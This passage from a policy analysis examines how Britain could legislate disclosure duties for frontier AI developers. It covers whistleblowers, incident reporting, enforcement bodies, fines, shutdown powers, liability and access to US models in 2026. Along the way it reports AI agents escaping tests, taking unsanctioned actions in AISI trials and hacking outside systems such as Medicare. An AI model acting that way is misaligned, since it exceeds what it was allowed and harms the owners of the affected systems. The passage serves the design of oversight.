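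The protection fits frontier AI poorly because developers have so few legal obligations to breach. An engineer who reported that a model could help someone make a biological weapon could point to a danger to health, but one who reported that a model had escaped from a test and copied a rival's trade secrets would have a weaker case, at least if no crime had occurred. A statutory duty to report would help both engineers, because a company that failed to report a listed incident would breach a legal obligation, and an employee who revealed this could rely on the existing Act.

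Workers also need somewhere to take the information. The Act makes it easier to claim protection for disclosures to "prescribed persons", mostly regulators named in secondary legislation, than for disclosures to the press. Britain has no frontier AI regulator, but ministers could add one to the list as soon as Parliament created it. The EU's AI Office already accepts anonymous reports from developers' staff and contractors.

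British whistleblower protection would help few of the people who know most about frontier models, since many of them work in the United States. California's 2025 law on frontier AI mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not help a software engineer who notices an incident.

A developer cannot dismiss outside evaluators as it can its own employees, but it can refuse to give their organisation its next model. A statute could prohibit developers from punishing an evaluator for reporting an incident to the regulator by withdrawing its access. Developers could still withdraw access for other reasons, so the evaluator would have to show that the report was the cause.

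### Too many reports

Before the AI clause existed, MPs raised the danger of over-reporting. One told the Commons committee in February 2026 that uncertainty about which incidents to report would "dramatically increase the burden" on companies and regulators (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate*, 2026). The same MP said some regulators already lacked the resources to oversee existing cyber rules effectively.

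There were 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of AISI's July tests. At that rate, a developer that carried out 10,000 similar runs a month and had to report every such action would send about 1,560 reports a month. If one in 20 of the actions reached a system outside the test, a duty limited to those would produce about 78 reports a month, which a small team could read. The remaining actions could go into a quarterly table.

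The NCSC, which would receive some of these reports, heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro. That workload is a good argument for keeping the list of urgent events narrow, but a weak one against reporting altogether, because the government can hardly decide which failures matter without knowing how often they occur. The specialist team that Narayan has said will respond to major incidents involving AI agents will also need reports to act on.

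### Self-incrimination

A company that reports an incident may be supplying evidence against itself, though its risk under British criminal law is uncertain. The main offences in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 require a person to know that the access or act was unauthorised, so prosecutors would struggle to convict a company whose AI agents hacked someone without its knowledge. They would have a better case if staff had seen the hacking and let it continue, which an honest incident report might reveal.

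CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) found that American law may also lack a clear answer on who is liable when AI agents hack without authorisation. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make developers criminally and civilly liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

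Under such a law, developers' legal risk would begin before any incident. A capability evaluation showing that a model can break into a network would establish that its developer knew of the danger. If British law required the developer to send that evaluation to a regulator, American prosecutors might later seek it, and Parliament could not grant immunity from American law. But the evaluation would be in the developer's own files anyway, so the British duty would add less legal risk than the developer might fear. A developer that refused to test would still be at risk, because the American bill also covers developers with "reason to know".

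Parliament can deal with the British part of the problem. In *Saunders v United Kingdom* in 1996, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that prosecutors had denied a former chief executive of Guinness a fair trial by using answers that government inspectors had forced him to give. Since then, British statutes have commonly restricted the use of compelled answers in criminal trials. A frontier AI law could do the same but still let prosecutors use records that existed before the regulator asked, such as an agent's logs. It could also make prompt reporting a reason to reduce a penalty. Full immunity would go too far, because a company could escape responsibility for recklessness by reporting it.

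### Tipping off attackers

Criminals can learn from a detailed report how to repeat an attack. The risk is greatest when many organisations share the weakness it describes. According to Smith, someone using OpenAI's tools discovered a vulnerability in October in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use. If a developer had to publish such a discovery within 24 hours, criminals could exploit the vulnerability before most of those websites had installed a fix.

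This objection applies to early publication, not to a confidential report. Security researchers already report flaws privately before publishing them. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to repair a flaw before making it public. A statute could likewise require the developer to tell the government and the software's maker at once, and publish the technical details after the repair. It would need to set a final date for publication, or a company could keep an embarrassing incident secret by never finishing the repair.

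The delay should not apply to victims. Australia could not check what else an agent had seen in its Medicare systems until OpenAI told it about the access. A developer can warn a victim privately before it knows how the agent got in, and doing so does not give anyone else instructions for an attack.

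## Who would enforce the duties, and with what powers?

A developer that withholds a test result or reports an incident late will face no penalty unless an authority can detect the breach and punish it. AISI sees more of the relevant evidence than any other public body but cannot impose penalties. Ministers have not named an enforcer for a frontier AI law, and committees, peers and research groups disagree about whether it should be AISI, a new body or the existing regulators.

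### The candidates

AISI could start enforcing the duties soonest. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), written by a supporter of a ban on superintelligence, proposes AISI as the regulator because of its technical expertise. Few people can build a test like Zero Energy or judge whether a developer has run one properly. A second public body would have to recruit from the same small group, and until it succeeded, it would depend on AISI or the companies to understand each model.

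The Tony Blair Institute argued in 2024 that developers would lose trust in AISI if it had regulatory powers. Companies now show AISI unfinished safeguards, but they might show it much less if its staff could use that evidence to fine them. The institute wanted a law that made AISI independent of ministers but gave it no enforcement powers. Its model was the National Data Guardian, who issues guidance on health data and leaves enforcement to the Information Commissioner.

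Aviation supports the argument for separating investigators from enforcers. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why aircraft crash without assigning blame, and the Civil Aviation Authority enforces the rules, so pilots can speak more freely to investigators. But the Office for Nuclear Regulation both assesses operators' safety cases and prosecutes offenders. Operators still cooperate because they cannot run a reactor without its permission. The AI Security Institute (AISI) depends on developers' goodwill largely because it has no legal powers, so losing that goodwill would matter less if the law gave it some.

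The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee would keep AISI as technical adviser and create a separate regulator. That regulator would need enough experts of its own to question AISI's findings, or it would enforce whatever AISI concluded. The Tony Blair Institute accepted that Britain might eventually need a new regulator for frontier AI, and noted disagreement about when. Ministers could hold the powers in the meantime and begin at once, but they might have to stop a company's model while seeking its investment.

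The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a single independent body to cover AI across all sectors. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reported that at least 13 regulators had responsibilities for AI, but none was dedicated to it. A job applicant rejected by recruitment software may not know which regulator to approach, and some areas, such as educational technology, have none. In June 2026 the Labour peer Baroness Alexander asked ministers whether they accepted the case for an AI oversight body, according to Westminster Brief.

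Lord Harper, a Conservative, opposed a single regulator. According to Parallel Parliament, he wanted existing regulators to apply common principles and balance those principles against their duties on growth and innovation. The best argument for this is that people who already inspect banks or medical devices know what a dangerous failure looks like in those fields. Labour ministers have taken a similar position. According to Westminster Brief, one told the Lords in February 2026 that the government would "legislate where necessary" but otherwise relied on its principles and existing enforcement.

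Regulators told MPs and peers that month that legal powers would not be enough without more money and closer cooperation. According to the Tony Blair Institute, by 2024 the government had allocated £10 million to prepare regulators for AI, compared with £400 million for AISI until the end of the decade.

The main problem with regulating frontier models is that an unreleased model belongs to no sector, and more money would not solve that. Parliament would have to add such models to one regulator's remit. Ofcom is a plausible choice because it already demands information from technology companies. But Ofcom could not enforce its first safety duties under the Online Safety Act until about 17 months after the Act became law in October 2023. A new body would probably need longer.

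### The Commons committee's report

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, whose 11 members come from three parties, published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. Its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the first hearing, on 13 October, when former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explained why they had left over safety concerns. MPs then put that evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind before questioning AISI and officials. They agreed the report four weeks later.

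The committee's case for regulation is partly economic. Using OECD estimates, it calculates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but argues that people will not adopt AI they don't trust. The figure is the top of a range, and because it is an estimate of the benefit of AI, it doesn't show how much regulation would add.

Five of the ten gaps correspond to the three duties: access to models, independent verification, controls on internal use and training, safety evidence before release, and incident reporting. The other five are:

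- no definition of unacceptable harms and risks;
- no power to restrict or halt deployment;
- weak safeguards for models that nobody can recall;
- inadequate liability and compensation;
- too little protection for whistleblowers.

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to SCL, the new regulator could order outside checks of developers' safety claims, halt dangerous training runs and tests, hold back or ban a release, and shut down a service whose risks the developer cannot control.

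According to the report, one kind of law is unlikely to be enough. Its proposals combine targeted legislation with a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for individuals, criminal offences for misusing models and an international convention. The report calls on ministers to explain how these would work alongside existing law.

A developer could report a danger on time, hand over every test result and still breach the duty to prevent harm by failing to act. Courts would have to decide how much prevention was enough, as they do under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable".

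Waiting for the next session could delay enforcement until spring 2030, after the general election due by August 2029. This assumes that the session opens in late 2027, the bill takes a year to pass and the regulator then needs 17 months to prepare. To start sooner, ministers would have to introduce the bill this session or hold some of the powers themselves at first.

The committee also gave ministers three months, until 18 February 2027, to publish objectives for Britain's presidency of the G20. Burnham has since said he will seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20, according to 10 Downing Street. That meets only part of the recommendation, because the committee said negotiations abroad must not delay safeguards at home.

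### The human rights committee's report

The Joint Committee on Human Rights began its inquiry in July 2025 and received more than 70 written submissions. Its report of 14 September 2026 is mainly about organisations using AI in ways that treat people unfairly. Examples include profiling that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic prisoners, and software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause.

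*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) counts 20 recommendations and 39 conclusions in the committee's report. The committee wants a bill that gives full effect to the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the UK has signed but not ratified. The bill would state broad principles and leave the details to codes of practice, which a regulator can update faster than Parliament can amend an Act.

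It would ban subliminal techniques, software that infers people's emotions, and inappropriate profiling or use of biometric data. It would also ban very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including by evading human control. The committee's examples are artificial superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical AI that matches humans across most intellectual work). Ministers would consult the public on the exact list.

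Systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone supplied or used them. If the regulator were slow, a company would have to wait for approval, whereas under the Commons committee's power to prohibit deployment it could go ahead unless the regulator acted in time. An understaffed regulator would therefore delay harmless products if approval were required, and let dangerous ones through if it had only the power to prohibit.

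According to ITPro, the proposed regulator would also be the central contact for people worried about AI, and could set codes of practice and impose sanctions. Such a regulator would suit someone harmed by an employer's software, but the Commons committee's narrower regulator is a better fit for the three duties on frontier developers, because most of the work would be examining a few models closely.

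The government was due to reply to the human rights committee by 14 November. On 17 November, Ludlam and colleagues still described the reply as expected, and none appears to have come by early December. If ministers meet the customary two-month deadline, they will reply to the Commons committee by 18 January 2027.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the human rights committee in oral evidence published by UK Parliament that "static forms of regulation" may not suit where AI is going. Codes of practice would partly address that concern, but a fixed list of prohibited systems would not.

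### The private members' bills

Lord Chris Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill passed the Lords in May 2024, but the general election stopped it. He reintroduced it in March 2025, and it lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in 2026. Holmes's *The case for an AI Bill* (2026) begins with the government's hope that AI will "turbocharge" the economy.

His bill would create an AI Authority to find gaps between regulators' responsibilities, align their approaches and accredit auditors. Companies that train AI would have to give the Authority a record of the third-party data and intellectual property they used. Any business that developed, deployed or used AI would have to let accredited auditors examine its systems, and ministers could set penalties in regulations. The bill does not specifically require a developer to report that its model can attack a water company, or that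 it has done so.

Alex Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, introduced in September 2026, would ban superintelligence outright. The text drafted by ControlAI defines this as AI that can seriously damage UK security because it can neutralise or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Developing it intentionally or recklessly would be a crime punishable by up to life imprisonment. On conviction, a court would have to order the relevant model weights, code and hardware to be forfeited and, normally, destroyed.

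The draft also prohibits automated AI research in which the AI helps set the agenda or methods, unless a person approves each stage. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that companies already use AI to build their next models. If they do so in Britain without that approval, the ban could affect current research as well as future systems.

The draft requires some disclosure, mainly from suppliers of computing power. Suppliers that the minister designates would have to keep a register of their customers, and any supplier would have to report a suspected offence. Developers' test results could also become evidence against them, because the draft presumes a substantial risk of developing superintelligence if a company's work materially improves a listed skill, such as hacking.

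Prosecutors would still have to show that the company ignored that risk or unreasonably went ahead. Even so, the presumption gives developers a reason to avoid tests that might reveal an improvement, but a disclosure statute depends on developers running such tests. The draft partly counters this by requiring courts to consider any failure to act on warnings or test results. In a drafting error, the penalty for failing to take required precautions refers to section 13(7), which requires the minister to review an assessment, instead of section 13(9), which contains the offence.

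| | Lord Holmes's bill | Sobel's bill | A disclosure statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Businesses that develop, supply or use AI | AI developers and suppliers of computing power | Frontier developers |
| What the state learns | What data companies trained on | Who buys computing power, and for what | What models can do and what harm they cause |
| Could a dangerous model go ahead? | Yes, unless another law stops it | No, if it meets the definition of superintelligence | Yes, unless the statute adds a power to stop it |

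*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to back Sobel's bill, but that the government said it was not the right approach. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that the bill would go little further without government support. The Commons listed its second reading for 13 November, but it is unclear whether MPs debated it that day. If a private member's bill runs out of time on a Friday, one MP's objection is enough to stop it.

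### How large a fine?

A duty to disclose needs a penalty that a large company would notice. For a developer with a worldwide turnover of £20 billion, the EU's 3% cap on fines for providers of general-purpose models and the Online Safety Act's 10% cap give very different maximums:

3% × £20 billion = £600 million

10% × £20 billion = £2 billion

If the developer expected to earn an extra £1 billion by releasing a model without the required tests, a £600 million fine would still leave it £400 million better off, even if the regulator was certain to impose it. A £2 billion fine would outweigh the gain if the chance of paying it was above 50%. California's law on frontier AI caps fines at $1 million per violation, and a company of this size receives that much revenue in less than half an hour.

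ControlAI's draft has the same 10% cap and adds a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover for continuing offences. For this developer, that would be about £2.7 million a day. A similar daily fine would suit cases where a company keeps refusing to answer an information notice, because the total fine would grow until it replied.

A cap on fines based on turnover works badly for a developer funded by investors rather than sales. The Online Safety Act sets the maximum at £18 million or 10% of revenue, whichever is higher. Under the same rule, a developer that had raised £5 billion but sold nothing would risk a fine of no more than £18 million. A frontier AI law could add an alternative cap based on the cost of training the model. It would also need to specify whether "turnover" means the developer's own or its parent company's, which would make a very large difference for Google DeepMind.

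### Powers to stop a model

A fine punishes a company but does not stop a model that is breaking into other people's systems. The table lists stronger powers, the cases where a regulator might need them, and the nearest British precedents, none of which is exact.

| Power | When it might fit | British precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Order a correction | A safety filter fails a test | Improvement notices under workplace safety law |
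| Pause training or testing | An agent escapes from a test | Prohibition notices under workplace safety law |
| Block a release | Required safety evidence is missing | Medicines that need a licence before sale |
| Suspend a service | A model on sale causes harm that its developer cannot control | Court orders restricting access to websites under the Online Safety Act |

A pause in training is the easiest order to reverse, because developers save copies of a model as they train it and can resume from one. But if 50,000 chips cost $2 an hour each to rent, leaving them idle costs $2.4 million a day. A regulator unsure of its evidence might therefore order a pause of a few days while AISI investigates, and need stronger evidence to extend it.

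Blocking a release may set the developer back against competitors, but customers keep the services they already use. Suspending a service is more disruptive, since a hospital or bank may have built systems on the model. The regulator would also need narrower powers, such as ordering the developer to disable one dangerous function. For an open-weight model, the regulator would have to act before publication.

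### The rejected kill switch

According to Mondaq, some peers also proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system, or the closure of premises, as a last resort. This emergency power was meant for catastrophic risks to critical infrastructure, national security or human life.

The government rejected the idea. The Cabinet Office told BBC News that the UK cannot "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere. This is a good argument against expecting a British shutdown power to control AI worldwide, but a weaker one against the amendments, which would also have let a minister shut down an AI system in a British data centre while it was attacking the electricity grid.

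Other objections to the power are stronger. It could not stop an agent running on foreign computers, and switching off a data centre could cut off hospitals and banks that use it. Ministers may also have similar powers already. As introduced, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill lets them direct the organisations it covers to act against threats to national security. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows emergency regulations, which last up to 30 days and need Parliament's approval. Neither was designed for AI, so a company might dispute an order to shut down a model.

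The government rejected the kill switch, but that did not rule out the powers that the Commons committee later recommended. A regulator could use these powers after examining a developer's evidence, without waiting for a catastrophe. Ministers could still raise the same objection to suspending a service, since a model suspended in Britain would remain available elsewhere.

### Appeals

A regulator may misjudge a model, and the mistake could cost the developer a great deal of money. The Commons committee wants companies, the public and Parliament to know what right of challenge they have. One question is whether an order should remain in force during an appeal.

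Under British workplace safety law, an appeal automatically suspends an improvement notice, but a prohibition notice stays in force unless the tribunal decides otherwise. Under similar rules for AI, a developer told to improve its record-keeping could wait for the result of its appeal before complying, but one whose model had escaped from a test would have to stop while its appeal was heard.

Parliament would also have to decide how much of the regulator's reasoning a tribunal could reconsider. Under the Online Safety Act, the Upper Tribunal applies the principles of judicial review to decide whether Ofcom acted lawfully, fairly and rationally. In data protection appeals, a tribunal can also review the facts and substitute its own decision.

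Suppose a regulator blocks a model because the model broke into a test network, and the developer says a badly configured router made the attack too easy. Under judicial review, the developer would have to find a legal fault in how the regulator reached its decision. In a full appeal, its experts could show that the test was unsound. A full appeal is fairer to the developer, but it takes longer and needs a tribunal that understands the evidence.

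Some evidence may be secret, since AISI works with the security services. British courts can hear such evidence in closed sessions, where a security-cleared lawyer represents the company but cannot show the company the evidence. The company's engineers might then be unable to point out a technical mistake. Outsiders could seek judicial review of a decision to let a model go ahead, but they would struggle unless the regulator had to publish its reasons.

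### Liability

Fines go to the state, so a person or business harmed by a model would normally have to sue for compensation. To win a negligence claim, they must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused their loss. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not require proof of fault, but it covers only injury and damage to private property. It is also unclear whether software supplied online counts as a product under the Act. A business could not use the Act to recover profits it lost because an AI agent hacked its systems.

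The Joint Committee on Human Rights objects that developers can pass liability to less powerful companies that deploy their models. A small employer might have to compensate a job applicant for discrimination by software it could not inspect, under a contract that stopped it from recovering the money from the developer. The committee wants whoever is best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it. Parliament could restrict such contract terms, or let the applicant claim directly from the developer. A direct claim would help if the employer had gone bankrupt, but the applicant might have to prove that the model was at fault, not the way the employer had used it.

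Victims and prosecutors could both use a developer's capability evaluations as evidence that it knew of a danger. Even if the regulator had to keep the evaluations confidential, a court could order the developer to produce its own copies.

The statute should also say whether a victim can sue simply because a developer broke its reporting duty. Existing laws differ on this. People can claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of data protection law, but since 2013 employees have generally had to prove negligence even when their employer broke health and safety regulations.

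The damage from a serious failure could exceed everything a developer owns. British nuclear law deals with a similar problem by making operators liable without proof of fault, up to a limit, and requiring them to hold insurance or other funds to pay claims. A frontier AI law could do the same, although insurers would have few past incidents to base premiums on.

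## Could the UK enforce duties on developers based abroad?

Parliament can pass a law that covers companies anywhere, but a British regulator can force a company to obey only through something it has or wants in Britain. American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, often months before anyone in the UK can buy them. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because it has its headquarters in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet.

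In April 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that "companies operating in the UK are subject to UK laws", according to Computer Weekly's *Science, Innovation and Technology committee chair questions UK’s tech sovereignty approach*. A law on frontier AI would have to define "operating in the UK", and a narrow definition would not cover a model until it went on sale.

### What connects a foreign developer to Britain

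| Connection | Stages it could cover | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Service offered to UK users | Release, plus records of earlier stages as a condition of sale | Models used only in-house or sold only abroad |
| UK office or staff | Any stage at which people in Britain work on the model | The company can move the work |
| UK data centre | Training, testing or use on machines in Britain | The company can use machines elsewhere |
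| Public contract | Release and later updates | Models the state does not buy |

Sales to British users are the most useful link between the UK and a foreign developer, because the law can make those sales conditional on disclosing earlier work. A drug company that wants to sell a medicine in Britain has to show the regulator its trial results, including those from other countries. A statute could similarly require a developer to provide its records of training, testing and internal use before offering a model to British customers.

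OpenAI and Anthropic both have London offices, so a regulator would have managers to question and assets to pursue in the UK. A British subsidiary may hold few technical records, so the duty would have to apply to the whole corporate group. If companies faced heavier duties for employing researchers in the UK than for selling to UK customers, they would have a reason to move those researchers abroad.

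Parliament could enforce the duties indirectly by forbidding cloud companies to host a model in Britain if its developer had ignored a legal notice. Computer Weekly reports that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft have almost 80% of the British cloud market. The ban would cut off many business customers without the developer's cooperation, though they could still connect to the model on servers abroad.

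Ministers could impose duties through public contracts without waiting for an Act. A contract for an NHS chatbot, for example, could require the developer to let AISI test each major update. If the developer refused, the government could stop buying the product, but it could not fine the company for models it sold to others.

Caputo and colleagues proposed a clause for systems with substantial and foreseeable harmful effects on the UK. It could apply to a developer with none of these connections, but they meant it as a backstop and warned against asserting too much domestic power abroad. The regulator would struggle to collect a fine from an American company with no British assets, because American courts do not normally enforce other countries' penalties.

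### The Online Safety Act's record abroad

The Online Safety Act 2023 already covers foreign services that have a significant number of UK users or target the UK market, and some that do neither but pose a material risk of significant harm to people in the UK. Ofcom's experience of enforcing the Act is the best British evidence of whether such rules work.

Large companies have mostly complied. When duties to keep children away from pornography took effect in July 2025, Reddit, X and Pornhub introduced age checks for British users. Some smaller services withdrew from the UK instead. When Ofcom investigated file-sharing sites, several blocked British visitors, while others installed software to detect images of child abuse. Blocking protects British users to some extent, though people can get round it by disguising their location.

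The American message board 4chan ignored an information notice from Ofcom, which fined it £20,000 in October 2025, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. 4chan refused to pay. It had already sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington, arguing that the British demands violated its rights under the US Constitution. Ofcom can ask a British court to make internet providers block a site, but a block would not give Ofcom the information it had asked for.

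The leading American developers are more like Reddit than 4chan, because they have paying British customers and offices in London. A Chinese developer that publishes its model's weights and has no British staff is more like 4chan. The UK duties may also conflict with Chinese law, which forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval.

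But Ofcom's successes only partly indicate whether the UK could enforce a law on frontier AI against developers abroad. A website can add age checks for British visitors alone, whereas a developer cannot limit disclosure to Britain in the same way, because it would have to show British testers the same model that it sells or keeps private everywhere else. Its own government may object to British testers seeing the model, as the events of 2026 showed.

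### How Britain's access to models became uncertain in 2026

In April AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, according to The Star. A minister told the Lords on 16 June that AISI had also received Fable, a related model for general use, before its release (Westminster Brief).

By then the US government had begun to control access. An executive order of 2 June asked companies to submit models voluntarily for testing 30 days before general release. Ten days later the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to stop "any foreign national" from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone.

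The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the US government first let selected American organisations use Mythos 5, then lifted the order at the end of June. The EU had negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos and lost it within days of Anthropic's offer.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that AISI had not received it beforehand, although comparable American bodies had. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch. The EU's cyber security agency began testing the older Mythos 5 that month but did not get 5.1 either.

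AISI confirmed part of this in a letter, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. AISI wrote that Anthropic had "made clear" at the release that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. The passage does not identify who decided on that restriction. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners, which suggests that the government had some influence over the decision.

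On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. According to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, Politico's sources were a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. The US official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, also anonymously.

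AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in early September. That fits the policy the official described only if American testers had finished with the model first. If they had not, the policy was applied less consistently than the official said.

Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, claimed more than this evidence supports. He wrote that AISI "won't be granted access" to new models, and connected the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. According to Stan, Politico named only Mythos 5.1 as a model that AISI had not received.

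According to Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had restored access after lobbying by Narayan. The next day Narayan said at Imperial College London that AISI was "now conducting rigorous evaluations" of the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine reported that testing had "resumed", but Narayan did not say that. He said the government had been working to "retain" access. The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed any loss beyond Mythos 5.1.

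| Claim | Evidence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 at its release | AISI's letter | Confirmed |
| The White House asked for models to be withheld | Anonymous American and British officials | Credible report, not officially confirmed |
| AISI lost access to other models | Press accounts | Unconfirmed |
| The White House reversed its policy | The Telegraph | Reported |
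| AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon by 12 October | Narayan's speech | Confirmed |
| AISI later received Mythos 5.1 | None | Unknown |

Narayan's example came from Google, which was not one of the two companies in the reported request, so it does not show that Anthropic or OpenAI had changed its practice. AISI's December report on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is better evidence of a change. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the time to restore access at 17 days. That is also the gap between the British official's confirmation and Narayan's speech, so the figure may measure only the time between those two announcements.

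### Would a legal right of access have helped?

If the UK could demand access to a model only once the developer offered it in Britain, it probably could not have demanded access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic released that model only to American organisations. The EU's power to demand access has the same limit, because the AI Act applies only to models on the EU market.

If the statute did cover a model, the statute's value would depend on what the other government had done. The White House reportedly only made a request in September, so a company that received a British legal notice could have told Washington that it was legally required to comply with the notice. The company might still have sided with Washington, since RUSI points out that good relations with the US government can bring a developer valuable contracts.

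The order in June left no such choice. An American company that broke it could have faced prosecution at home, so it would almost certainly have accepted a British fine instead. British courts can order disclosure despite a foreign ban, after weighing how likely prosecution is, but they cannot protect a company from American prosecutors. British ministers can also forbid people in the UK to comply with certain foreign demands, under the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which Parliament passed largely in response to American antitrust cases.

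Sending British experts to work inside American laboratories would not avoid the problem, because an order against "any foreign national" would have shut them out along with Anthropic's foreign staff.

The closest precedent is a dispute over Apple's encrypted backups. In early 2025 the Home Office reportedly used its surveillance powers to demand access to backups that Apple itself could not read. Apple stopped offering that level of encryption to new British users. After months of American pressure, the US Director of National Intelligence announced in August that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, though press reports said the Home Office later issued a narrower one. Britain had to negotiate with Washington even though it had a legal power to use and Apple had shops and millions of customers in the country.

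A statute on frontier AI could address such conflicts by excusing a company from a penalty if a binding foreign order prevented it from complying, but barring it from selling the model in Britain until AISI had tested it. The company would have to tell the regulator about the order if it lawfully could. Ministers would then know that an untested model existed, but little about what it could do.

### Britain's bargaining position

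Britain has about 69 million people and the EU about 450 million, so a developer would lose far fewer customers by leaving Britain than by leaving the EU. High fines do not make up for Britain's smaller market. Suppose, using invented shares, that the developer in the earlier example, with a worldwide turnover of £20 billion, gets 4% of it from Britain and 20% from the EU.

| | Annual sales there | Maximum fine | Fine as a share of annual sales |
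|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, with a 10% cap | £800 million | £2 billion | 250% |
| EU, with a 3% cap | £4 billion | £600 million | 15% |

The company could pay the EU's maximum fine from less than two months of its EU sales. The maximum UK fine would exceed two years of its UK sales, even before deducting costs, so leaving the UK might be cheaper than risking the fine. Basing the maximum fine on worldwide turnover can therefore push a company to leave a small market as well as to comply. A regulator could reduce the risk of companies leaving by relying on daily fines and reserving the maximum for deliberate deception.

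A company can also delay a product without leaving the market. Meta launched its social network Threads in Britain and the US in July 2023 but kept it out of the EU until December, citing regulatory uncertainty. The EU's larger market did not prevent that delay, so Britain's would not either. Delaying a chatbot would mostly be an inconvenience, but delaying a model like Mythos could be dangerous, because British banks and hospitals could not use it to find flaws in their systems while criminals elsewhere might have a similar model.

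The US can also apply pressure through trade. In September 2025 the two governments signed a Technology Prosperity Deal, which also promised closer work between AISI and its American counterpart. Three months later the US suspended it, reportedly out of frustration over British trade barriers, including the digital services tax and food standards. A law on frontier AI could easily become another source of frustration. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer who represents 4chan against Ofcom, suggested that Britain might get earlier access to American software if it were not "the global leader in censorship" (The Next Web). He speaks for an opponent of British regulation, but his comment shows how a dispute over one internet law can affect access to software covered by another.

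AISI's expertise gives Britain some influence in return. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that AISI's American counterpart has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. A developer that wants a thorough outside test of its safeguards has few better options than AISI. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute doubts that this influence will last. The Next Web reports his view that any British strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The June order supports his view, since AISI's expertise could not have overridden it. The tests of OpenAI's models published in December suggest that AISI is still useful when Washington does not object.

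The government is also spending £1.6 billion on British AI companies and hardware (Westminster Brief). Researchers at the University of Surrey consider it almost impossible for Britain to compete directly with American and Chinese developers. They suggest running frontier models on machines in Britain, so that a foreign government could not switch them off remotely, and seeking guarantees of access from other governments. These measures would reduce the harm from a dispute, but they would not let a regulator see a model that its developer had never sent to Britain.

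### Open-weight models from abroad

A regulator could ask hosting websites to remove a foreign open-weight model, but it couldn't recall the copies people already have. After publication, a British law could at most restrict how companies in the UK use the model.

The AI Security Institute found that the recent Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber attacks as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

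AISI can test freely available models without anyone's permission, so the lack of a legal right of access matters little for those models. The short gap between closed and freely available models makes early access to closed ones more valuable. If AISI learns that a new American model can break into a hospital network, Britain may have about half a year to secure its hospital networks before a freely available model can do the same. Losing access for three months could halve that time. This assumes that the gap is similar for other dangerous skills, which AISI's comparison did not cover.

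### Relying on other countries' rules

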